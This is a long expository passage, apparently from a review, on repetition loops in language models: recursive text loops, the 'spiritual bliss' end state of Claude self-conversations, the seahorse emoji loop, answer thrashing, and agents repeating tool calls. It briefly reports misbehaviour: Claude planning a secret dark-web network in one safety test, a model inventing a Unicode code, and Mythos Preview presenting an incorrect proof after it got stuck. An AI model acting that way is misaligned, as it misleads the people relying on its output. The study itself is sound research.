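A text on a limit cycle should return to it after a small disturbance. Wang and colleagues ran a related test in which they changed 5 percent of the text at the end of every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66 and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Because they disturbed the text every round, the test does not show whether it would recover from a single disturbance.

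In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini in loops of 30 steps, inserted a passage at a single step, and observed where the run ended. The end states are clusters of texts with similar content, so they are much broader than an exact cycle of wordings, and Kaplanski calls them only "attractor-like".

In the main experiment, the model repeatedly continued a text, with each output added to its context. Two runs with no insertion ended in different clusters about 35 percent of the time, from random sampling alone. Inserting about 40 tokens that fitted the running text raised this to 50 percent, but the rate leveled off near 67 percent, so the insertion accounted for at most 32 percentage points. Inserting off-topic text had almost no effect.

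Whether a run stayed away depended on how much the loop remembered:

| Text kept in the context | Left the original cluster and stayed out | Stayed in the cluster the insertion led to |
|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 36% at 400 tokens | about 16% at doses up to 400 tokens |
| Everything | 50% near 400 tokens, 75–80% at 1,500 | 51% at 1,500 tokens |

With the shorter memory, the inserted passage drops out of the context within 10 to 15 steps, so a run may return to its original cluster simply because the passage is gone, even if the cluster's pull is weak. With the full history, the passage stays in the context and influences every later step. When Kaplanski made large insertions by repeating one passage, 54 to 58 percent of runs stayed out of their original cluster, compared with 74 to 79 percent when the insertions mixed different passages.

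When a model's output replaces its context, almost any insertion moves the loop because the inserted text becomes the next state. The loop's apparent fragility therefore comes from the setup. When Kaplanski let the model read the insertion once without writing it into the next state, only 12 to 32 percent of runs switched.

One of these loops used paraphrasing, and the experiments by Wang and colleagues help explain its result. Swapping in a synonym keeps the meaning intact, so the text can return to its old cycle. A sentence on another subject starts a new cycle, and the instruction to paraphrase does nothing to bring the old subject back. The loop can therefore be stable against changes in wording but not changes in meaning.

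### Two copies of the same model

When two models converse, each one's reply becomes the other's input, and both usually see the whole transcript. Anthropic had two copies of Claude Opus 4 converse under open-ended prompts, such as one telling them to pursue whatever they wanted. It described the results in the model's system card (2025), a report on its pre-release tests.

In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases, emoji or empty messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had not trained the model to behave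 this way.

The pattern also appeared in automated safety tests that gave Claude a particular task or role. About 13 percent of these interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one, Claude began by planning a secret network on the dark web and ended with short Buddhist phrases. Such different starting points suggest a wide basin of attraction, but Anthropic did not report pushing conversations out of the bliss state to see whether they returned to it.

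Later Claude models ended up elsewhere. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) compares several generations, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model:

| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanging single emoji | 66% |
| Opus 4.6 | Exchanging single emoji | 57% |
| Mythos Preview | Discussing why the conversation can't end | 55% |

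The bliss pattern disappeared with the 4.5 generation. The conversations still ran down, but their subject changed with the model's training. Some began with a small task or question the models had invented, but lost this direction within a few turns.

Other companies' models have their own end states. In experiments from early 2026, copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design elaborate technical systems whatever the opening prompt. In one conversation, a prompt that explicitly forbade this worked for about 20 turns, and then the models produced a branching decision procedure. When the subject was climbing, the models stayed on topic but analyzed it as if diagnosing a faulty machine.

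The same experiments produced much more literal loops with Olmo, a family of open models whose developer also publishes versions saved during training. From all five opening prompts, two copies of a version saved while the model was learning to imitate example answers ended up exchanging the same messages word for word, with a period of two turns. Versions from the next stage of training, which teaches a model to prefer better answers, covered more varied subjects. Connecting a model to itself therefore doesn't always produce exact repetition, although even the finished Olmo models sometimes exchanged goodbyes endlessly.

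### Conversations between different models

When both speakers are the same model, an observer cannot tell whether one is leading the other or both are heading in the same direction anyway. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) compares these conversations with ones between different models. Seven models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one speaker in favor and one against. The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content, subtracted the average for the topic, and looked at the positions of the final replies.

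When a model debated itself, its final replies tended to cluster apart from those of other models. Ko and Geiping support this with a score that divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's replies by the spread of the model's own. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, but exceeding 1 is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the distance already includes the spread of both sets and the score can never fall below 1. Two identical sets would score 2, and only Gemini Flash scored far above that. Their plots are better evidence, since they show the models' replies starting close together and then separating, as are repeated runs that ended in similar places. The replies also separated when the models weren't assigned to argue for and against.

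In mixed pairs, the two speakers usually ended up closer together than they did apart. Ko and Geiping define this contraction as

contraction = 1 − (distance in the mixed debate / distance between the self-debates).

Across 17 pairs of models, the two models' final replies were on average 23.6 percent closer together after they debated each other than after each debated itself. This contraction was largest for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, at 68 percent, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly farther apart. Some of the closeness may come from the subject matter, because two speakers in the same debate answer each other's points, while the self-debates are separate conversations.

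The influence was also uneven. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 percent of the way from its own usual end point toward its partner's, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 27 percent. These figures probably overstate the pull, especially for models whose replies vary a lot, because the reference point is a single reply. Any chance feature of that reply adds to its distance from the partner, so a new reply without that feature seems to have moved closer. The models also moved sideways, by about 80 percent of the distance between the two end points, so a mixed conversation doesn't simply end at an average of the two.

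The wording of the debates gives clearer evidence that one model influences another. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners did so more than they had when debating themselves. Anthropic independently found that when Haiku 4.5 talks to itself, the conversation is the main topic half the time. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, among others, drew their partners toward flattery instead.

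### A preference, or mutual imitation?

One explanation is that these end states reflect what the models prefer to do when nobody gives them a task. This would explain why the end states are consistent across prompts and why Opus 4 sometimes abandoned an assigned role. In a separate test that offered it pairs of tasks, Opus 4 tended to choose tasks that left it free to do as it liked. When Anthropic showed it the bliss transcripts, it said the exchanges were joyous, if the models experience anything at all, and should continue.

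The rest of the evidence from Opus 4 fits this explanation less well. The same choice test found no consistent preference for any topic. One participant in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum discussion of possible explanations, points out that a model following its preferences should have moved toward the tasks it rated highest, which included a guide to building a cheap water filter. A model can also call a state joyful without having steered toward it.

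When Anthropic let the two copies end the conversation at any point, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual stage. If they had been aiming for bliss, we would expect them to continue until they reached it, unless they could not foresee where the conversation was going.

The rival explanation is that each copy picks up a slight tendency in the other's message and returns it a little stronger. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argued for this in 2025. If every reply were 10 percent warmer than the last, 30 replies would make the conversation about 17 times as warm. Bowman and Fish, Anthropic staff who had worked on these experiments, discuss the idea in *Claude Finds God*. Bowman thinks it is about right. In his view, training gave Claude a habit of making conversations warmer and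 more open-hearted, and 50 rounds of this lead to mantras and spiral emoji.

These conversations calm down, whereas amplification alone would make them more and more extreme. Fish points out that they pass through distinct phases, from philosophy to mania to near silence, when simple reinforcement might have produced ever deeper philosophy. He is also surprised that one theme dominates so consistently. Similarly, in Ko and Geiping's results, models that discussed a topic without assigned roles settled at a stable level of support instead of drifting to an extreme. Something must therefore limit the amplification. The forum discussion suggests that each turn makes the exchange simpler and harder to contradict, which would explain why two speakers who agree on everything run out of things to say.

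A single model can also take up this theme. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes single GPT, Claude and Gemini models that made similar claims about consciousness when prompted to attend to their own processing. Two copies without a task may create the same situation, since being an AI is the most obvious thing they have in common. In Anthropic's examples, they mention being AIs in the first message.

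The mixed debates show that imitation and a model's own tendencies both matter, and that the balance between them depends on the model. But Claude Haiku's resistance to its partners does not prove that it prefers to talk about the conversation, because a fixed habit of commenting on it would have the same effect. For Opus 4, an amplified habit is the better explanation overall, because the copies left early when they could.

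The lack of an exit may also explain how the Mythos Preview conversations ended. In one, a copy said it would treat the next symbol as the last word and not answer it. The other copy thanked it and agreed, but the experiment required 30 turns, so they kept exchanging emoji and goodbyes.

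## Models that notice an error and keep making it

Models that try to print a seahorse emoji, and some Claude models during training, write something wrong, identify it as wrong, announce a correction and then write something wrong again. The student model that kept running into the same contradiction about divisibility by 22, by contrast, never found its mistake.

### A request for an emoji that does not exist

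In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT would wrongly say that a seahorse emoji exists, print a horse or a fish, apologize, and print another wrong animal, sometimes dozens of times. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) confirms that a seahorse has never been on the official emoji list of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code.

The best-known analysis is Theia Vogel's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). In a passage that *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes, Vogel suggests two sources for the false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. Models may have learned it from the many people who also remember one, or people and models may both have inferred it because Unicode has so many other sea animals. Unicode rejected a formal proposal for a seahorse emoji in 2018.

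A false belief alone would produce one wrong answer, not a loop. The rest of Vogel's explanation concerns the last step of the computation. The output layer holds a list of numbers u(i) for every token i in the vocabulary and compares it with the model's final hidden state h:

z(i) = u(i) · h.

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The temperature formula turns the score z(i) into a probability. To print an emoji, the model needs a hidden state that matches that emoji's list. For a seahorse, the hidden state is roughly "seahorse" plus "emoji". *Is there a seahorse emoji?* compares this to word2vec, an older method that represents words as lists of numbers that can be added. The same sum works well for a horse or a fish because the vocabulary can express those emojis.

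A made-up example shows what happens when it can't. Each list has only three numbers, for "sea", "horse" and "emoji". Let h be (0.9, 1.0, 1.2).

| Candidate | List | Score | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2.2 | 38% |
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2.1 | 34% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 1.9 | 28% |

A seahorse emoji would have the list (1, 1, 1) and a score of 3.1, well ahead of the others. Without it, the horse wins narrowly. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the output layer has no way to signal that nothing fits. (Real emoji often take several tokens, so the selection happens in pieces, but the difficulty is the same.)

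### What the probe can show

Vogel looked for the "seahorse plus emoji" state in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with a method called the logit lens. Normally only the final hidden state goes through the output layer, but the logit lens also puts the hidden states of earlier layers through it. According to Oliver's *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, this shows which tokens the model would favor if it had to predict at that layer. Just before the emoji, Llama's middle layers favored pieces of "sea horse" together with the beginning of an emoji. The final layers then selected an emoji that exists.

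This is good evidence that the model was preparing to output a seahorse rather than, say, confusing seahorses with horses, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the loop. *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the method, warns that the lens shows only part of what happens inside a model. The lens also only reads the hidden states. A stronger test would change the "sea" part of the state and check whether the printed animal changes too. The method also needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply it to ChatGPT or Claude, the models whose loops became famous. The claim that they fail for the same reason is inferred from their similar behavior.

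Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, describes the problem as a gap between a model's knowledge of the world and its knowledge of its own output vocabulary. Vogel thinks reinforcement learning may narrow this gap because it trains the model on text it wrote itself. A model trained only to continue human text has had no training on its own failed emoji.

### From a wrong emoji to another attempt

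The model can't check the emoji until after writing it. The horse is then part of the context, where it doesn't match the promised seahorse, so a remark such as "wait, that's a horse" becomes a likely continuation. The model can only add text and can't delete the horse, so it announces the right emoji again, builds much the same hidden state and outputs the closest available emoji. Having a rejected horse in the context makes a second horse less likely, which is probably why the animals vary.

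A model can notice the error in this way just by reading. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) supports this with a different kind of mistake. Researchers pushed models' internal activity toward an unrelated subject while the models were answering, and the models sometimes broke off and started again. In 146 such episodes, certain internal features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in episodes without a correction, which might suggest some inner monitor. But the models also restarted when the researchers simply placed off-topic text in the context, so the visible text was enough to prompt a restart.

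Failed attempts can make the model more likely to give up, because they are evidence that the seahorse emoji doesn't exist, but they can also make another guess more likely by establishing a pattern of guessing and apologizing. Heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes an exchange in which ChatGPT went through horses, unicorns and sea animals before reaching the right answer and suggesting a combination of emoji as a substitute.

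A model can return to an error even after reaching the right answer. In one exchange posted online, Claude 4 offered a unicorn and an octopus, then correctly concluded that there was probably no seahorse emoji. When the user asked whether it was sure, it went back to offering wrong emoji, this time a wave and a seal.

### Do newer models still do it?

Most of the newer models in a series of polls by the AI company Opper correctly said that there is no seahorse emoji. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 all said so when one poll asked for the emoji if it exists. In another poll, GPT-5.4 also answered correctly, but Grok 4.20 insisted that the emoji exists and made up a Unicode code for it. In a third, GPT-5 instead maintained that the emoji had been official for years, even after the other models had argued against it.

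These are single answers, so they don't show how often each model fails, and they don't cover the newest models. They also mostly test whether a model believes the emoji exists, which is the belief that starts the loop. A model that says no at the outset doesn't have to print the emoji, but it might still get stuck if something persuaded it to try. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji*, Claude Opus 4.5 said yes before printing a squid, then noticed the squid and withdrew the claim in the same reply, but the poll still counted its vote as a yes.

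### Computing 24 and writing 48

The seahorse loop depends on a missing token. In the second case, the model has the right answer available and writes it several times. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). It had already seen the behavior while training Opus 4.5.

The example is a geometry problem in which Opus 4.6 has to find the area S of a triangle. It arrives at

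−(1/2)S = −12,

which gives S = 24 when both sides are multiplied by −2. The model writes 48, works out 24, and then gives the final answer as 48. It remarks that it keeps writing 48 by accident, insists in capital letters that the answer is 24, and writes 48 again. At one point it suggests that a demon has possessed it. The answer it finally gives contains a correct derivation of 24, followed by 48 in the box for the result.

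Anthropic often saw this on problems where the training data contained a wrong answer. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a program typically compares the model's answer with a stored label and rewards a match. In this case the label was 48, so training rewarded the wrong number.

Even a rare mistake can become the usual answer this way. Suppose the model at first writes 48 in one attempt out of 50, so the odds of 48 against 24 are 1 to 49. If each round of training doubles these odds, they reach 64 to 49 after six rounds, making 48 the more likely answer. After ten rounds, its probability is about 95 percent. The model presumably learns this exception without losing the correct algebra because the same training includes many other problems, correctly labeled, on which that algebra earns the reward.

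Anthropic found support for this account inside the model. An attribution graph, which shows how internal features contribute to a particular output, traced the written "48" back to a feature that promotes saying 48. This feature was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Its description of the activity at one token in the problem statement included the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

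The timing is the most informative evidence because the feature was active before the algebra began, so a slip in the algebra could not have activated it. The oracle's wording is weaker evidence because the oracle is a model and can write plausible but wrong descriptions. Both findings come from one transcript, and Anthropic doesn't report switching the feature off, which would show whether the loop depends on it.

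### Why the wrong answer keeps coming back

If only 24 and 48 are in contention, the probability of writing 48 depends on the difference d between their scores:

p(48) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

When 24 and 48 have equal scores, the model is equally likely to write either. When 48 leads by 1, the model writes it in 73 percent of attempts, and when 48 leads by 3, in 95 percent. With a lead of 3, the model would need about 21 independent attempts on average to produce a 24, and greedy decoding would never produce one. Even after writing 24, the model may still write 48 in its final answer, because it has to choose between the two numbers again.

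The attempts are not independent in practice, since every 48 stays in the context. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows how strongly a written answer can affect what follows. It gave models a correct chain of reasoning that ended in a wrong stated answer. In 500 trials, the main model tested repeated the wrong answer 63 percent of the time and gave the correct one 28 percent of the time. Such copying may well help explain the later 48s in the triangle problem, though it can't explain the first.

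A model's answer can also contradict its reasoning without a wrong label in training. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studied how models answer multiple-choice questions under pressure from a user. In some cases, Qwen3-32B's reasoning reached the correct option but its answer named another. Right after the reasoning, the correct letter was still the most probable one in about 84 percent of these cases, so the wrong letter usually overtook it only as the model wrote out its answer. These cases were concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested a wrong letter. The competing answer in those rounds came from the conversation, whereas in Opus 4.6 it came from the weights.

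### Signs of distress

Anthropic discusses answer thrashing in the part of the system card that deals with the model's possible welfare. A feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, and by Anthropic's estimate in about 0.5 percent of all reinforcement learning episodes. It was also active in many long chains of thought whose text showed no distress, so it doesn't identify thrashing. A frustration feature was active in some thrashing episodes and also when the model was merely stuck. In one such case, Opus 4.6 transformed an integral I until it had

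I = π²/3 − 4(π²/12 − I/4) = I,

which is true but gives no information about I. It exclaimed that it had found another tautology. There was no second answer competing with the first here, so frustration can accompany a loop without being evidence of such a conflict.

When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 about answer thrashing, one instance said it might be a genuinely bad experience, because something external to its reasoning was overriding its own computation. This describes the transcript fairly but adds little evidence about the mechanism, partly because some of the interviewed instances had read a draft of the system card. And the tendency to write 48 is external only to the written reasoning, since it is stored in the same network that does the algebra.

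### Variable names and milliwatts

Later cases weakened the link between thrashing and wrong labels. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model also thrashed over things such as variable names in code. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page that summarizes these findings, describes two examples. In one, the model kept writing "81.0 mW" although it had concluded that the answer was 405 or 810 mW. In the other, it tried to write the name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault", and wrote, "I literally cannot help myself".

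Anthropic now thinks that memorized sequences of any kind, including memorized answers, can cause the behavior. This explains the variable name more naturally than a wrong label would, because graders don't normally check a name in the middle of a program separately.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly one in 10,000 transcripts, and that it was about 70 percent less common in training Mythos Preview than in training Opus 4.6. If the first figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about one in 3,000. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop, but it mentions that signs of negative emotion sometimes helped it find and fix badly framed training tasks, which may have removed some of the causes. It doesn't expect to see thrashing at an appreciable rate in ordinary use, which makes sense if thrashing requires the model to encounter something it memorized in training.

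In most episodes, the model eventually recovers and gives the correct output. Occasionally it stops correcting itself and returns something empty, such as a list with no entries. Across 40 episodes, internal representations of stubbornness and outrage rose on average when the model first wrote the wrong word, stayed high during the failed corrections and returned to normal once it recovered. Representations of calm and contentment followed the opposite pattern. The model's internal activity therefore reflects the error from the start, but these averages can't show whether this helps it recover.

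### An unreachable target and two competing ones

The domestic oven from the beginning would level off near 625 °C if its heater stayed on permanently. If someone sets the thermostat to 700 °C, it measures the shortfall correctly and keeps the heater on, but the oven stays about 75 degrees short. The seahorse emoji request is similar. The model detects the error and changes its answer to reduce it, but no available output would bring the error to zero. Unlike the oven, which settles at one temperature, the model moves from one animal to the next. In both cases, more feedback about the error doesn't help, and the way out is to give up the target, which for the model means saying that there is no seahorse emoji.

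A model can also get stuck when the task itself, rather than the model's vocabulary, puts the target out of reach. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. The model soon recognized that the problem was underspecified, but it kept trying and repeatedly said it was stuck. It then settled on a trivial special case, reworked it 56 times, and finally presented an incorrect proof.

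Answer thrashing is more like a room with a heater set to 25 °C and an air conditioner set to 20 °C. Both work properly, but between 20 and 25 °C each undoes what the other does. Measuring the temperature more accurately won't help, but removing one device will.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that self-correction is a real ability only when it rests on something concrete, such as a tool result or a retrieved fact. A search of the Unicode list should be enough for the seahorse, because it would supply the missing fact. In the triangle problem, though, the model already has the fact it needs. A calculator that returns 24 would add support for 24, but the model would still have to copy the number into its answer, which is the step that fails. Letting a program insert the calculator's result directly would be safer.

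The idea of a rival target also fits answer thrashing better than it fits the horse case. The model returns to 48 after each correction, and the score used in training counted that final answer as a success. Printing a horse was never rewarded, and the horse is just the closest output to the original target.

But a system competently pursuing 48 would look for an argument that leads there, for instance by misreading a length or dropping the factor of one half. Opus 4.6 briefly accepts 48, yet it keeps deriving 24 and even writes that derivation directly above the wrong result, where any reader can see the contradiction. This looks more like a fixed response to a familiar problem than a plan, and the variable name fits the description of a fixed response even better.

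Two changes to the triangle problem could help show whether the model writes 48 to get the reward or because it memorized that response. The first is to alter a length so that the correct area becomes 30. If the model still writes 48, it is responding to the problem's appearance rather than its content. The second is to tell the model that the grader will accept only 24. The model should then write 24 if it is seeking the reward, and still write 48 if it memorized the response.

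## Agents that repeat the same tool call

Agents repeat themselves even though they see the result of each action, such as an error message, and can use it to choose the next one. This feedback should make them less prone to loops than models that only write text. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu et al., 2023) tested 27 models on eight kinds of task, such as querying a database or doing chores in a text-based house. Tasks went unfinished mainly because the agent ran out of turns or repeated itself for many turns. The study puts both in one category, so it is unclear how many of these failures involved repetition.

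MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems by Cemri, Pan, Stoica and their team, is based on more than 1,600 runs. Step repetition is the most common of its 14 failure types, at 15.7 percent according to Meiklejohn (2026) in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*. The 14 percentages add up to 100, so this is a share of the recorded failures, not of the runs.

*DeLoop* (October 2026), by Chen, Singh and colleagues, is the most detailed study of repeated tool calls. It measures how often agents repeat calls, tests what causes the repetition and trains agents to stop.

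### A search that keeps finding the same server

Most of the experiments use CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling tools. In one task, an agent running on Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds an unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at that position. After some other work, the agent ran the same search twice more and got the same server both times. The result could not change until the agent marked that server as visited, which it later did, ending the loop.

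Let a(t) be the tool call at step t and o(t) its result. Chen and colleagues count step t as a looping action if

a(t) = a(i) and o(t) = o(i) for some earlier step i,

ignoring differences in spacing and in the order of arguments. In the example, the second and third searches are looping actions. A run loops if it contains at least one.

This definition requires much less than a sustained cycle. A single repeat is enough, even if it comes long after the original call, and the agent may move on immediately afterwards. Qwen3-8B's looping runs averaged 6.5 looping actions when the agent worked from summaries. The definition can also misclassify calls. If a command to move one step forward returns "done" every time, the second step counts as a repeat even though the agent has moved. If each result includes the current time, repeated calls are never counted.

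Programs that interrupt stuck agents generally wait for several repetitions. The detector in OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, reacts when an action has produced the same result at least four times or failed at least three times, or when two actions have alternated for at least six cycles (OpenHands documentation, *Agent Stuck Detector*). It ignores timestamps when checking for repetition and can halt the run. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a rule triggered by three identical calls among the last 20, whatever they returned. It first inserts a warning and then asks the user. The developers added the rule after agents kept trying to read a file that did not exist.

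The three server searches would not trigger the OpenHands rule, but they would trigger the second rule if they fell within 20 calls. The second rule would also interrupt an agent that repeats a call for a good reason, such as checking whether a long job has finished.

### Working from a summary

Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so many agents use context compression, which replaces older history with a summary. In CodeGym, compression started when the history exceeded 4,096 tokens. The program kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the model summarized the rest. The limit was 1,400 tokens for the Gemini models because they finished their tasks in less text.

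| Model | Runs with a loop, full history | Runs with a loop, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

Llama does not loop more with summaries, but most of the other models loop considerably more. Qwen3-8B also looped more when compression happened earlier. Its loop rate was 51.0 percent with a limit of 8,192 tokens and 64.7 percent with a limit of 2,048.

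Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a single compression in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and saved its state whenever an agent's history was about to be compressed into a summary. From each saved state, they ran the agent several times with its recent history intact and several times with the summary. Across 590 saved states, the agent's first action was a blocked or failed call about 11 percentage points more often with the summary than with the intact history. Repeats of earlier calls rose by only 3 points at the first action, but by more at the second.

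Most context compressions do limited damage. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), Min, Wu and colleagues found that 151 of 197 compressions lengthened the rest of the run, but only 12 added more than five steps. Eleven lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

Compression also removes one obstacle to a true limit cycle, because repeated shortening can return the context to an earlier state. If a summary leaves out a search that changed nothing in the outside world, the agent is roughly back where it was before the search and will probably run it again.

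### Deleting one action from the history

Chen and colleagues tested this by editing the history. At each of 300 points where Qwen3-8B was about to choose an action after a compression, they had it choose eight times with its latest call and result in the context and eight times without them. It repeated the call in 3.3 percent of choices with the call and result present and in 48.8 percent without them. Because nothing else differed, their absence must have caused the increase.

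A second experiment used 150 points where the agent had looped and 80 where repeating the call was reasonable because the same call had returned something different before.

| What the context contained | Repeats where the agent had looped | Repeats where a retry made sense |
|---|---|---|
| History before the call first ran | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same, plus a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
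| The same note, plus the result the call would return | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| History ending right after the call ran | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Full history up to the decision | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Full history without the record of the call | 53.3% | 64.8% |

With the full history, the agent repeats a call far more often when there is a reason to, so it isn't just avoiding every call it has seen before. In a related test, a one-line statement of the call and its result worked almost as well as the original record, so the wording hardly matters. But the record's effect weakens over time. At the points where the agent had looped, the repeat rate rose from 4.9 percent immediately after the call to 16.5 percent by the time of the decision.

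A record of a tool call makes an agent less likely to repeat the call, so deleting the record can start a loop. This is the reverse of plain text generation, where repetition reinforces itself.

### Repeats with the record still in view

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of runs with nothing removed from its context, so missing records can't explain every loop. Under compression, 25.2 percent of runs repeated a call that was still in the context word for word, and in another 32.1 percent, every repeated call had already been summarized. The increase caused by compression therefore comes mainly from summarized calls. In the remaining loops, the agent still has the record of the call but doesn't use it.

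Better summaries helped surprisingly little. When the summary included a ledger of the actions the agent had tried, 62.7 percent of runs still looped, more than with the standard summary. A memory from which the agent could retrieve earlier steps lowered the rate to 42.7 percent. Min and colleagues also doubt that lost information fully explains the loops. Under the tightest limit, they compared what agents did at the point where a run had ended. Agents stopped in 66.6 percent of samples with the full history, 44.6 percent with a summary, and 77.2 percent when they had lost only their oldest messages. Perhaps agents can recognize that a task is finished more easily from a few recent messages in their original form than from a description of the whole run.

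Chen and colleagues then blocked repeated calls. When Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already run, the program returned the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call again. The agent still proposed such calls in 71.3 percent of tasks, compared with 69.8 percent without the blocker. It took almost as many steps and solved almost as many tasks as it had without the blocker. If the agent had been repeating the call to achieve some goal, it should have tried another approach once the call stopped working.

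Telling the agent when a detector found it stuck did no better. Runs still averaged 14.85 steps, compared with 15.00 without this reminder. (The loop rate cannot measure this remedy, because a run already counts as looping by the time the reminder appears.) But in *RADAgent* (2026), a system that automates a type of DNA analysis, a reminder ended the repetition in 12 of 14 cases. The agents there tended to repeat a call when their work was already done, and the reminder made them write a summary, which is easier than finding the missing step of an unfinished task.

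Random sampling didn't reduce looping either. At a temperature of 0.7, 63.3 percent of Qwen3-8B's runs looped, up from 57.3 percent under greedy decoding. The sampled runs were also about two steps longer, so the agent had more chances to repeat something.

### Why looping runs fail more often

Chen and colleagues compared looping and loop-free runs for six models with summaries. All six failed more often in looping runs, with an average failure rate of 59.5 percent, compared with 33.4 percent in loop-free runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48 percent of its looping runs and 12 percent of its loop-free runs. Qwen3-8B failed in 85 percent of its looping runs and 68 percent of its loop-free runs.

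Hard tasks could produce such a gap even if loops did no harm. Suppose an agent attempts 500 easy and 500 hard tasks, and looping makes no difference to its success on either kind:

| Tasks | Looping runs | Of these, failed | Loop-free runs | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Hard | 300 | 240 (80%) | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| All | 400 | 250 (62.5%) | 600 | 200 (33%) |

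The totals resemble the averages across the six models, although the loops in this example cause no failures. Run length has a similar effect, because an agent that cannot find the answer keeps going until it reaches its limit, and each extra step is another chance to repeat a call.

Repetition is also common in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied the MAST categories to agents that diagnose computer outages. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of runs with repeated steps differed by only 12 percentage points between successful and failed runs. A much better sign of failure was the agent wrongly confirming its own result, which happened in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. Most repeated tool calls were failed calls that the agent sent again without correcting them.

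When Qwen3-8B kept its full history in CodeGym, calls that differed only slightly from earlier ones were more common in tasks it solved, and exact repeats were more common in tasks it failed. Slight variations are often part of a sensible search. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in about half of its looping runs, so a rule that stopped it at the first repeat would cut off many successful runs.

### Training an agent on its own way out

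The training method, also called DeLoop, relies on many agents eventually leaving a loop. It takes the history just before a looping action and pairs two possible continuations, the repeated call and the first later action in the same run that is neither a looping action nor the same call. In the server example, these are the repeated search and the later command to mark the server as visited. A program can collect such pairs without knowing whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6 percent of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

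The model then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimization, a standard method for training on better and worse answers. For each of the two actions, let r be the logarithm of its new probability divided by its original probability. The training minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × (r(exit) − r(repeat))), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)),

and β is set to 0.05. Before training, both values of r are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. In one training run, r ended at about −7 for the exit and −92 for the repeated call. The difference of 85, multiplied by 0.05, is 4.25, which brings the loss down to about 0.014.

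In this run, the repeated call and the exit both became less probable, but the repeated call became far less so, which means the model learned mainly to avoid repeating the call. The choice of exit still matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced the exits with random actions from the same history, 41.9 percent of runs still looped. When they trained the model only to imitate the exits, without the repeated calls as bad examples, 37.7 percent still looped.

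| Agent, working from summaries | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own pairs | 6.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained only on pairs from other environments | 55.3% | 31.3% |
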